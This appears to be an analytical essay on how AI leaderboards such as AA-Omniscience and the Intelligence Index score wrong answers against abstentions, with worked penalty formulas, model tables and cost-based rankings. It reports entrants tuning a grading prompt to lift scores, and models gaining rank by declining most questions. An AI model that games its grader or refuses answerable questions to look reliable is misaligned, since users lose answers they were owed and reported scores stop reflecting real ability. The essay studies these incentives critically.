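A subtler problem is that entrants optimised for the grader as well as the scoring rule. Xia and colleagues couldn't see the official grading prompt in 2025, so they tried several of their own and kept the one whose scores best matched the official results. They thought this prompt was much stricter than a human grader and marked many correct answers wrong, but they used it anyway to get a better score. A model trained against a grader like this will learn to withhold some answers that a user would have accepted.

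### Penalties in human exams

Exam boards have penalised wrong answers for decades, but usually much less heavily. The SAT, an American university admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. At that penalty, answering raised a student's expected score only if their chance of being right was above 20%, which is the chance of guessing right at random. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance and should have guessed.

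In an experiment with SAT practice questions, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014) found that women skipped more questions than men when wrong answers carried a penalty, even when they knew the material equally well. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) studied Chile's national university entrance exam before and after it dropped its penalty. Dropping the penalty cut the gender gap in skipped questions by 70% and narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among strong students.

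A test that penalises wrong answers measures willingness to guess as well as knowledge, and cautious students lose marks they could have earned. The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped the test's penalty in 2016 because it wanted students to give their best answer to every question.

For AI models, most of this argument favours penalising wrong answers. An exam is meant to measure what a student knows, and a wrong guess harms nobody. But a user may act on a chatbot's wrong guess, so buyers also need to know how willing it is to guess. An overcautious model would lose marks too, but its developer can retrain it. The exams do show that a buyer can't tell from a single net score whether a model lost points through ignorance or caution.

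### Would commercial developers respond the same way?

The CRAG contests show that developers can respond quickly to a penalty for wrong answers. Within a few months, small teams got modest open models to abstain much more selectively, and they said the scoring rule was the reason. Large AI companies have more money and better models, so a lack of ability probably isn't what stops them from doing the same.

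AI companies have much less reason than contest entrants to make their systems abstain so often. Contest entrants benefit only from ranking high, even if users would hate their system. A company sells the same model to people who want a quick guess and people who need to avoid mistakes, and a model that abstained on 61% of questions would lose many of the customers who want a quick guess. The penalty also has less effect on a company's ranking, because the hallucination rate is only a small part of the Intelligence Index, whereas the contest penalty applied to every question.

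Some of the contestants' methods also wouldn't transfer to a general chatbot, which has to deal with whatever people ask. The 2024 winner learned which questions its search tended to fail on, using training questions much like those in the final test. APEX could decide in advance not to answer whole categories of question. Moon's correction for overconfidence didn't carry over well to more obscure questions.

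## Did developers change their models once a major index counted abstention?

Commercial developers have faced a milder version of the contests' penalty since January 2026, when Artificial Analysis added a test called AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index. Google and several other companies soon released models that abstained much more often. OpenAI's leading models kept guessing until September.

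### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025 and was open about wanting to influence developers. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) criticizes accuracy-only scoring for encouraging models "(and the labs training them)" to attempt every question. The company also published 600 of the test's questions to help developers build more reliable models.

The original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

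The model has to answer from memory, without web search or other tools. Its instructions ask for just the answer, and say that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. Another language model then marks each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in those four groups,

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), and

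hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

For the coal question, "24.8" is correct and "25" is only partly correct. A partly correct reply adds nothing to the net score but doesn't count as a hallucination.

Only three of the first 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so its net score was about −10. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%.

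The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, but people often misread it. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item about the January change, defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers. Under that definition, the accuracy of 54% and hallucination rate of 88% that it reports for Gemini 3 Pro would add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly.

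### How much the Index counts it

The Index counts accuracy and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) as separate parts instead of using the net score. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* covers the January version, and Artificial Analysis published the later weights.

| Index version | Date | Accuracy | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
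| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

Two interim versions in September also included the test. In the first, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with unpublished questions, to make the Index harder for developers to game. AA-Omniscience's total weight has grown slightly since January, but non-hallucination now counts for less and accuracy for more.

None of the other eight tests in version 5 gives credit for declining, according to the scoring rules Artificial Analysis lists. AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on office software tasks, comes closest. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks one of the task's safety rules, so caution can protect points it has already earned, but a model that stops before doing anything also gets no credit.

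Artificial Analysis penalises false claims more heavily in its legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, but results on that test don't count towards the Index. In the test's latest version, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination (described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

### What the weights reward

Let *A* be a model's accuracy and *H* its hallucination rate, both written as fractions. In version 5 of the Index, AA-Omniscience contributes

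10*A* + 5(1 − *H*)

points out of a possible 15. Suppose the model guesses on one more of the *n* questions instead of abstaining, and the guess has probability *p* of being right. Its accuracy rises by *p*/*n* on average, and its hallucination rate rises by about

(1 − *p* + *pH*) / (*n*(1 − *A*)).

The 1 − *p* comes from wrong guesses, which add a mistake. The *pH* appears because even a right guess raises the hallucination rate a little. It removes an abstention from the questions the model didn't get right, so mistakes make up a larger share of those that remain. The guess raises the Index score when

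10*p* > 5(1 − *p* + *pH*) / (1 − *A*),

which simplifies to

*p* > 1 / (3 − 2*A* − *H*).

The threshold therefore depends on the model's current performance. The table applies the formula to two models from September 2026, using results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It combines September results on the original questions with October's weights, so the points illustrate the incentive and aren't the models' actual version 5 scores.

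| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 63% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| A guess helps if its chance of being right is above | 54% | 81% |
| Points from accuracy | 5.00 | 6.30 |
| Points from non-hallucination | 4.25 | 2.45 |
| Total | 9.25 | 8.75 |
| Total if all 15% were for accuracy | 7.50 | 9.45 |

GPT-6 Astra would lead by almost two points on accuracy alone, but the penalty puts Gemini 4 Argon ahead by half a point. That swing of about 2.5 points matters because only three points separate the top three models in version 5.

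The weights also penalize indiscriminate guessing. If Argon had guessed on every question it left unanswered and got a fifth of them right, its accuracy would have risen to about 58%, but its hallucination rate would have been 100%. Its total would have fallen from 9.25 to 5.85 points, whereas under accuracy-only scoring it would have risen from 7.5 to about 8.8.

The formula can penalize a model that rarely abstains for answering one more question correctly. In version 4.0, which weighted both parts equally, the threshold was 1 / (2 − *A* − *H*). For Gemini 3 Pro that comes to 172%, so even a guess that was certain to be right would have lowered its score. Out of 100 questions, it got about 54 right and 40 wrong and left 6 unanswered. Answering one of those 6 correctly would have raised its accuracy by 1 point, but it would also have raised its hallucination rate by about 2 points, from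 40 out of 46 to 40 out of 45.

This can still happen in version 5. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 on the current questions, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69% and a threshold of about 105% (or just under 100%, allowing for rounding). The flaw probably has little effect on developers, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one or an abstention always raises the score. But the Index does not reward such a model for answering more of the questions it knows.

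### How the models changed

The next table shows five developers' early and later results on the original questions. Most of the early figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page as it stood in March 2026, and most of the later ones come from its launch reports. The figure for GLM-5.2 is second-hand, from a forum thread called *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

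| Developer | Model | Released | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 54% | 88% | 40 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Sep 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | 38% | 51% | 32 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 44% | 80% | 45 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
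| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 59% | 92% | 38 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 43% | 58% | 33 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 46% | 61% | 33 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 46% | 36% | 20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | By Sep 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 41% | 64% | 38 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (updated) | By Apr 2026 | – | 17% | – |
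| Z.ai | GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | 29% | 90% | 64 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 27% | 34% | 25 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | – | 28% | – |

Artificial Analysis reported net scores of 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 in April and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Opus 4.7's accuracy and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are derived from those scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is derived from GPT-6 Astra's, which was 4 points higher.

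Small differences in the table mean little. Between January and March, the published figures for Gemini 3 Pro rose to 56% accuracy and a 91% hallucination rate, though the model was nominally the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers, which moved most models' overall Index scores by less than a point. A grader change of that size could not explain a drop from 88% to 50%, or from 92% to 51%.

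Google's first improvement looks like a real gain in abstaining on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3 Pro, and its accuracy didn't fall. If it had abstained at random, more than half of the answers it withheld would have been right. It may also have learned new facts that made up for some right answers it withheld, but it can't have withheld many unless it had learned a lot.

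Z.ai's improvement was even larger. GLM-5 got 39 fewer questions wrong in every hundred than GLM-4.7, though its accuracy was about 2 points lower. Accuracy fell more for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. The February 2026 version got 20% of the questions right, compared with 25% for the earlier version with reasoning. The February version's hallucination rate was 48%, while the earlier version's was 91% with reasoning and 75% without.

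Anthropic's models show no clear trend. The hallucination rate fell sharply with Claude Opus 4.7, but the larger Fable 5.1 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Fable 5.1 still has a much better net score than Opus 4.7, because it gets 21 more questions right per hundred and only about 4 more wrong.

### The new questions

In October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the dataset, with 3,000 questions. It removed the questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. Net scores fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. If models had been doing well by memorising the 600 published questions, their scores should have fallen much further.

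Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the new questions, down from 15% on the old ones. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain this drop, so it shouldn't be treated as a further improvement in the model. Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, has a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54. Its accuracy, calculated from those two figures, is about 59%.

Claude Opus 5.5 comes second with a net score of 48. Its accuracy is at most 66%, so its hallucination rate is at most about 53%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 58% on the old questions. Most of Anthropic's progress between the two models may therefore have come from more correct answers, not from abstaining more often instead of answering wrongly.

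### OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience and one of the highest hallucination rates. A user in *GPT-5.5*, a Hacker News discussion of the launch, complained that the model's hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus.

An OpenAI employee replied that the company didn't want hallucinations either, and offered several defences. The test doesn't allow web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. It doesn't reward a hedge such as "I think it's X, but I'm not sure". It favours models that ask clarifying questions, even if they would hallucinate after getting a reply. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy and had improved on an internal test of ChatGPT prompts that had led earlier models to hallucinate.

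The objection about hedging is mostly right. Under the test's instructions, models must give the answer without any explanation, which leaves little room for a hedge, and a wrong answer counts as wrong even if the model expresses doubt. However, some doubtful replies don't count as wrong. In one of the grader's examples, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, one of whom is correct, and the grader should mark that reply as not attempted. The point about clarifying questions is also fair, since a request for more context counts as an abstention.

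Whether GPT-5.5's higher accuracy makes up for its extra mistakes depends on how much harm a mistake does. In every hundred questions, it got about 11 more right and 17 more wrong than Claude Opus 4.7. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for trivia questions, but it seems unlikely for questions about tax or medicine.

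The employee also said that users should check anything important if the hallucination rate is above 1%, whether it is 30% or 70%. This is good advice, but users who don't follow it would be misled almost twice as often by GPT-5.5 as by Opus 4.7 on questions like these.

Despite the penalty, OpenAI could have the top model on the Index without making it abstain. At January's weights, AA-Omniscience added about 4.4 points to GPT-5.5's Index score and 6.9 to Claude Opus 4.7's. But GPT-5.5 did so well on the other tests that it led the Index by three points, as The Decoder reported.

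### What developers say about hallucination

The OpenAI employee ended by praising Anthropic's result and hoping that OpenAI would catch up on the test. So at least one person at OpenAI knew the score and wanted to improve it, but this doesn't show that anyone changed a model's training because of it. OpenAI's next result was worse, with GPT-5.6 Sol having a hallucination rate of 92%.

The rate then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis noted that this improvement, unlike some other models', didn't reduce accuracy. At June's weight of 4%, the fall would add about 1.6 points to the Index score. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of its gain came from elsewhere.

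OpenAI advertises fewer hallucinations, but the figures come from its own tests. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports the company's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that had been flagged for factual errors.

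These figures suggest that OpenAI was working to reduce false claims while the larger GPT-5.5 did badly on AA-Omniscience. But a count of false claims gives less information about abstention than a net score does. The count can fall because a model knows more, searches more, writes less or declines to answer more often. OpenAI's percentages don't separate these causes or show how many useful answers the model withheld.

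### Did the Index cause the change?

Among developers, Google's timing best fits a response to the new scoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out three months after AA-Omniscience launched and within weeks of that benchmark joining the Index. Three months is probably enough time to retrain a model to abstain, since teams in the CRAG contests did so in about that time. Google also had a meaningful incentive. At the Index's January weights, the new model's lower hallucination rate accounted for about 2.4 of the 9 points it gained.

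Gemini 4 Argon is better evidence that Google accepted a loss of accuracy. Argon was a far more capable model overall, scoring 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the September version of the Index, but its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 5 percentage points lower. An accuracy-only test would have counted that as a decline, but with version 5's weights the trade-off gains Argon more than a point. Google may well have made this choice with the Index in mind, though it would have made sense anyway for a company selling to hospitals or law firms.

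In February, Z.ai and Xiaomi also released models that abstained much more. The Index probably had something to do with these three large changes, since they came so soon after it began to count hallucinations. But other companies released models that hallucinated about as often as their predecessors, or more often. MiniMax's hallucination rate rose from 67% with M2.1 to 89% with M2.5. Alibaba's large Qwen3.5 model was at 89%, only slightly better than its Qwen3 Max Thinking at 92%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was at 94%, according to the forum thread, up from 82% for DeepSeek V3.2.

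Google's models also differed from one another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model in the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 82% in March. If Google was reacting mainly to the Index, it might have concentrated on the model most likely to top it. But it may just be harder to teach a small model when to abstain.

The Index does not easily explain OpenAI's record. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose while non-hallucination had its highest weight in the Index, and fell after Artificial Analysis reduced that weight. Part of the earlier rise may come from effort settings. GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 61% at medium effort and 80% at its highest effort, where its accuracy was also 6 points higher. Developers usually want to show their best overall result, and GPT-5.2 got its best result at the highest effort, which also made it guess more.

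Some models already abstained before the Index existed, so it can't have caused them to. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% when Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, and GPT-5.1, released the week before, had a rate of 51%. Anthropic was evidently training for honesty without a leaderboard that rewarded it. OpenAI had published an argument for penalising wrong answers two months before the launch. Customer complaints, the risk of lawsuits and better training methods could all have pushed developers towards abstention in 2026.

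AA-Omniscience most likely made an existing problem easier to see and gave some developers an extra reason to work on it. It probably influenced Google's choices more than OpenAI's. But unless a company explains why it changed a model, the evidence can't show whether it was responding to the score or would have done the work anyway.

### Does the change carry over to ordinary use?

Every model tested on AA-Omniscience gets the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Real users seldom say that, so a model could have learned to follow this kind of instruction better without becoming any more cautious in conversation. The abstention rates of Moon's small models changed dramatically with the wording of the prompt, which makes this a serious possibility. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent it, because a model can learn when to abstain on this type of test without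 seeing them.

Results on other tests are mixed. The Decoder reported in April that OpenAI and Google models tended to go along with the nonsensical questions in BullshitBench, while Claude models did best. If those Google models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, it still tended to answer questions it should have challenged, even after halving its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5 objected about as often as GPT-5.4 did, which is consistent with its small improvement in hallucination rate.

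A model with web search can look up many of the facts it doesn't remember. HalluHard tests this in conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, using 950 opening questions with two follow-ups each. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38% of cases with search.

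Opus 4.5 also did better than GPT-5.2 on AA-Omniscience, so their ranking carried over to HalluHard with search. But their hallucination rates were 22 points apart on AA-Omniscience and only about 8 points apart on HalluHard. The two tests define hallucination differently, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that search would narrow the gap, because a tendency to guess from memory does less damage when a model usually looks the answer up first.

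Both models predate the large changes of 2026. Running HalluHard on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, would show much more directly whether users got fewer false answers when the models' AA-Omniscience scores improved.

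## How should a leaderboard combine errors, abstentions, cost and delay?

Artificial Analysis gives accuracy and non-hallucination fixed weights in its Index and shows cost and delay on separate charts. Other designs can put a different model first. Suppose three invented models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Quick | Cautious | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 55 | 68 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 | 12 |
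| Abstained | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Charge per question | 1 cent | 2 cents | 20 cents |
| Delay | 2 s | 4 s | 60 s |

If a leaderboard publishes these figures as separate columns, Quick ranks first on accuracy, price and speed, Cautious ranks first on fewest errors, and Thorough ranks first on none of them. On a chart of accuracy against cost, only Quick would be on the Pareto frontier, because it is both the most accurate and the cheapest.

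### Fixed and stated penalties

A fixed penalty for wrong answers changes the models' ranking. The first three rows below score the replies in the table above. In the last three, the test instructions state the penalty in advance. Quick still answers everything, but the other two models adjust how often they abstain.

| Penalty per wrong answer | Quick | Cautious | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not stated | 70 | 55 | 68 |
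| 1, not stated | 40 | 50 | 56 |
| 3, not stated | −20 | 40 | 32 |
| 0, stated | 70 | 62 | 73 |
| 1, stated | 40 | 51 | 56 |
| 3, stated | −20 | 40 | 42 |

When the penalties are unstated, each model comes first once. The Thorough model leads when the penalty is between about 0.1 and 1.9 points, so whoever sets the penalty largely decides which model wins.

When the penalty is stated, Thorough always leads. At 3 points, it withholds 14 of its weaker answers and gets 60 right and 6 wrong. Cautious had led at that penalty only because its usual level of caution happened to suit it. Kalai and colleagues wanted to solve this problem with open rubrics.

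### One total in money

Neither kind of penalty counts the charge or the delay. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put everything in dollars. The average cost of asking a model a question is

charge + *d* × delay + *e* × share wrong + *a* × share abstained,

where *d* is the price of a second's delay, *e* the price of an error and *a* the price of an abstention. Each price is what the organisation using the model would pay to avoid that outcome, and the best model has the lowest total. This is close to the combined loss used to test chains of cheap and expensive models, with delay added.

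Here are the totals for the three invented models in three invented uses. In the market research example, the firm pays somebody $25 to find each figure the model doesn't supply. In the tax example, an accountant can answer the question for $20.

| | Idle curiosity | Market research | Tax question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an error | 5 cents | $50 | $100 |
| Price of an abstention | 4 cents | $25 | $20 |
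| Price of a minute's delay | 6 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| **Total for Quick** | 2.7 cents | $15.03 | $30.03 |
| **Total for Cautious** | 4.3 cents | $12.55 | $13.05 |
| **Total for Thorough** | 27.4 cents | $11.70 | $16.70 |
| **Total for always abstaining** | 4 cents | $25.00 | $20.00 |

Each model is best for one of the uses. Quick is a terrible choice for the tax question, where its total is higher than the cost of sending every question to the accountant.

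The prices also determine the right penalty. Leaving out charges and delay, the money total ranks models in the same order as a score with a penalty of

*L* = *e*/*a* − 1,

which gives an answer threshold of 1 − *a*/*e*. For market research, the penalty is 1 point and the threshold is 50%. For the tax question, they are 4 points and 80%. So the penalty depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention, and not on how bad an error is in itself. A mistake can be expensive and still deserve only a small penalty if having no answer is nearly as expensive.

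### How much does an error have to cost?

Zellinger and Thomson used their method to ask when a reasoning model is worth its extra cost. They compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long.

If delay costs nothing, the reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than 1 cent, according to the paper's summary, or 20 cents, according to its results section. If a worker spends five minutes redoing a task because of a mistake, the mistake costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that for serious work, companies should usually buy the most powerful model available.

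The result is much more sensitive to the price of delay. When delay costs $5 a minute, reasoning models generally win only if an error costs more than about $10. At $10 a minute, the paper's results section gives a break-even of $100, but its introduction gives $10. If a reasoning model costs 5 cents more per question and gets 25 fewer questions wrong in every hundred, it breaks even when an error costs 20 cents. If it also takes a minute longer per question, and delay costs $10 a minute, the break-even rises to about $40.

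The conclusion also depends on models being cheap. Zellinger and Thomson compared costs of 1 to 10 cents a question, but a long agent task can now cost several dollars. On the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort costs $8.77 more per task than GPT-6.1 Sol and scores 3 points higher. If those points meant three more successful tasks in every hundred, a failure would have to cost about $290 to justify the extra cost.

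The price of an error is the hardest number to find. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson start with an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 and estimate the chance that a given mistake leads to a lawsuit:

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333.

The 2/3 is the share of lawsuits that involve a genuine error, 1/100,000 is the chance that a diagnosis leads to a lawsuit, and 1/100 is the chance that a diagnosis is wrong. The resulting figure is the cost to the doctor and leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that used it would check too little from the patient's point of view.

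The paper's main experiments leave out the price of abstention, although the formula includes it. The paper did find that a model's ability to judge its own answers can matter more than its accuracy. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than a smaller Llama model when used alone, but it was the best first stage in a chain because it was better at recognising its own mistakes. An accuracy column would not have shown this advantage. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have slightly inflated its results.

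A leaderboard can use more than one set of prices for errors, abstentions and delay. Zellinger and Thomson suggest calculating the best model for a wide range of prices, and found that the same model often wins across much of the range. A website could publish each model's error rate, abstention rate, cost and delay, and let readers enter their own prices. This seems better than any single ranking, because someone with a tax question needs a different model from someone who is idly curious.

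### Ranking agents by cost

Cost matters most for agents, which may make dozens of model calls in one task. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argued that agent evaluations must control for cost. They ran each agent five times on 164 programming problems and plotted its accuracy against its total cost. They also pointed out that a customer can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. An agent therefore offers the best accuracy for its price only if it beats every such mixture of its rivals, as well as each rival alone.

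*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, which applies this approach to many tests and also plots token use. The accuracy figure comes from each agent's best run, so it may partly reflect luck.

A 2026 test of business software tasks, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), ranks models by accuracy but prints the cost beside it. These are three of its results:

| Model | Tasks passed, out of 555 | Cost of all tasks |
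|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 464 | $16.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 459 | $191.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 448 | $4.77 |

Claude Opus 5 comes second on accuracy but costs nearly 12 times as much as the most accurate model, so on these results there is no reason to choose it for this work. Gemini 3.8 Flash passes 16 more tasks than GPT-5.6 Luna for an extra $11.35, so, ignoring delay, it is the better choice of the two if a failed task costs more than 71 cents.

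Small gaps like these may be due to chance. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed 58,197 results from HAL and found that 27 of the 35 steps along its Pareto lines were statistically unresolved. On SWE-bench, the programming test, one run cost $34.16 and the leading run cost $170.78. The leader was 14.6 percentage points more accurate, but there were too few tasks to establish that it was really better, so a buyer could pay five times as much for no real improvement.

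Running more tasks would help, but testing agents is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 242 HAL runs cost about $46,000, or roughly $190 each. It also notes that Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular test of command-line work, doesn't record the cost of each run in as much detail as HAL, so some agent rankings can't be used for this kind of comparison.

### Less waste or less checking?

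Cost per task is now a headline figure in model comparisons. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was slightly more intelligent than its predecessor and cost about 17% less per task, and that OpenAI's new models made up most of the Pareto line. Developers therefore have a reason to lower cost per task, but it is unclear whether they do so by removing waste or by removing checks.

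A lower cost per task may reflect a lower price rather than shorter output. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra at 60% of the cost per task, "with discounted prices". Publishing token counts beside the cost, as HAL does, separates these two explanations, but it doesn't show whether the missing text was a useful check or a repetition of the question.

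Developers can cut some of the text a model writes without lowering its scores. GPT-6 Astra, for example, writes about a quarter more text at xhigh effort than at high, and scores 55 on the Intelligence Index at both settings. Its net score on AA-Omniscience, the measure Jackson and colleagues use, is 43 at xhigh and 44 at high. But some checks prevent rare mistakes, and an average over different tasks can easily hide their effect.

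A better test would compare how often an old and a new model are wrong when they answer, and whether each gets the same question right every time it is asked. If the new model does as well on both measures with fewer tokens, its developer has probably cut waste. None of the cost leaderboards reports both measures.

### Models that decline almost everything

Scores that credit abstention have a different weakness, because a model can do well on them by declining most questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Artificial Analysis reported that it declined the "vast majority" of questions and had a net score of −1. Its hallucination rate and net score together imply that it answered at most 1% of the questions correctly.

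A user on the model's download page asked why it was beating the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and called it "almost the ideal" system for retrieving knowledge. OpenBMB, which had deliberately not advertised the result, replied that a small model can get a high non-hallucination rate by often declining to answer, and that people should read the rate together with accuracy and the share of questions answered.

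So this doesn't look like an attempt to game the score, but it had a large effect on the model's ranking. When MiniCPM5-1B came out in May, non-hallucination made up 6.25% of the Intelligence Index and would have contributed about 6.2 of the model's 17.9 points. The model led Qwen3.5 2B, the best two-billion-parameter model, by 1.6 points.

The simplest remedy is to add a row for a program that always replies "I don't know", just as results for multiple-choice tests often include the score for random guessing. At the current weights, that program would get 5 Index points for never hallucinating. Artificial Analysis could subtract this baseline, or give credit for non-hallucination only to models that answer some minimum share of questions correctly.

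OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, is a less extreme case:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | −12 | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | −53 | 19% |

The first and third columns are Artificial Analysis' figures, and the others are calculated from them. MiniCPM5-2B scores 41 points higher than Qwen3.5 9B, but most of its answers are wrong. It answers half as many questions correctly, and the answers it gives are only moderately more reliable. Showing coverage and selective risk would make this obvious.

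Models that behave very differently can also get the same net score. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 43, with 71% right and 28% wrong. A model that got 43% right and abstained on the rest would tie with it. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model that abstained would still score 43, but Gemini 3 Pro would score −13. A leaderboard can distinguish such models by publishing scores at two or three penalties.

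Developers can also manipulate money totals by advertising only the prices at which their own model wins. Thorough's developer, for example, would advertise the result for market research and omit the one for tax. The operator should therefore fix a few sets of prices before testing the models, even if readers can also enter their own.

### Requiring the right answer every time

Average scores don't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time or fails unpredictably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score gives credit only if a model is consistently right across repeated attempts and variants.

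The five best of the 18 models got 96–98% right on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Across models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may not apply to text-only factual questions.

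A strict score changes the incentives considerably. If a model has a probability *p* of being right on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it gets four in a row right with probability *p*⁴:

| Chance of being right once | Chance of being right four times |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 97% | 89% |

Wild guessing adds almost nothing to the score, even though there is no penalty for mistakes. Checking adds much more than it does under ordinary accuracy scoring, since a check that raises the chance of being right from 90% to 97% adds 23 points instead of 7. In practice, the effect is weaker than the table shows because attempts aren't independent, and a model may make the same lucky guess four times.

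Consistency scoring still gives no credit for abstention. If a model is right three times and says "I don't know" once, it fails the group of four, just as it would if the fourth answer were wrong. A leaderboard should report the two cases separately. Repeated attempts also multiply the cost of testing. This is manageable for short questions, but four attempts per task would have raised HAL's bill from $46,000 to $184,000.

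### Objections to pricing mistakes

Leaderboards should also test every model without a stated penalty, because users rarely state one and many small models barely respond to one. In the invented example, a user who doesn't mention the stakes will get 12 wrong answers in a hundred from Thorough, compared with 6 at a stated penalty of 3.

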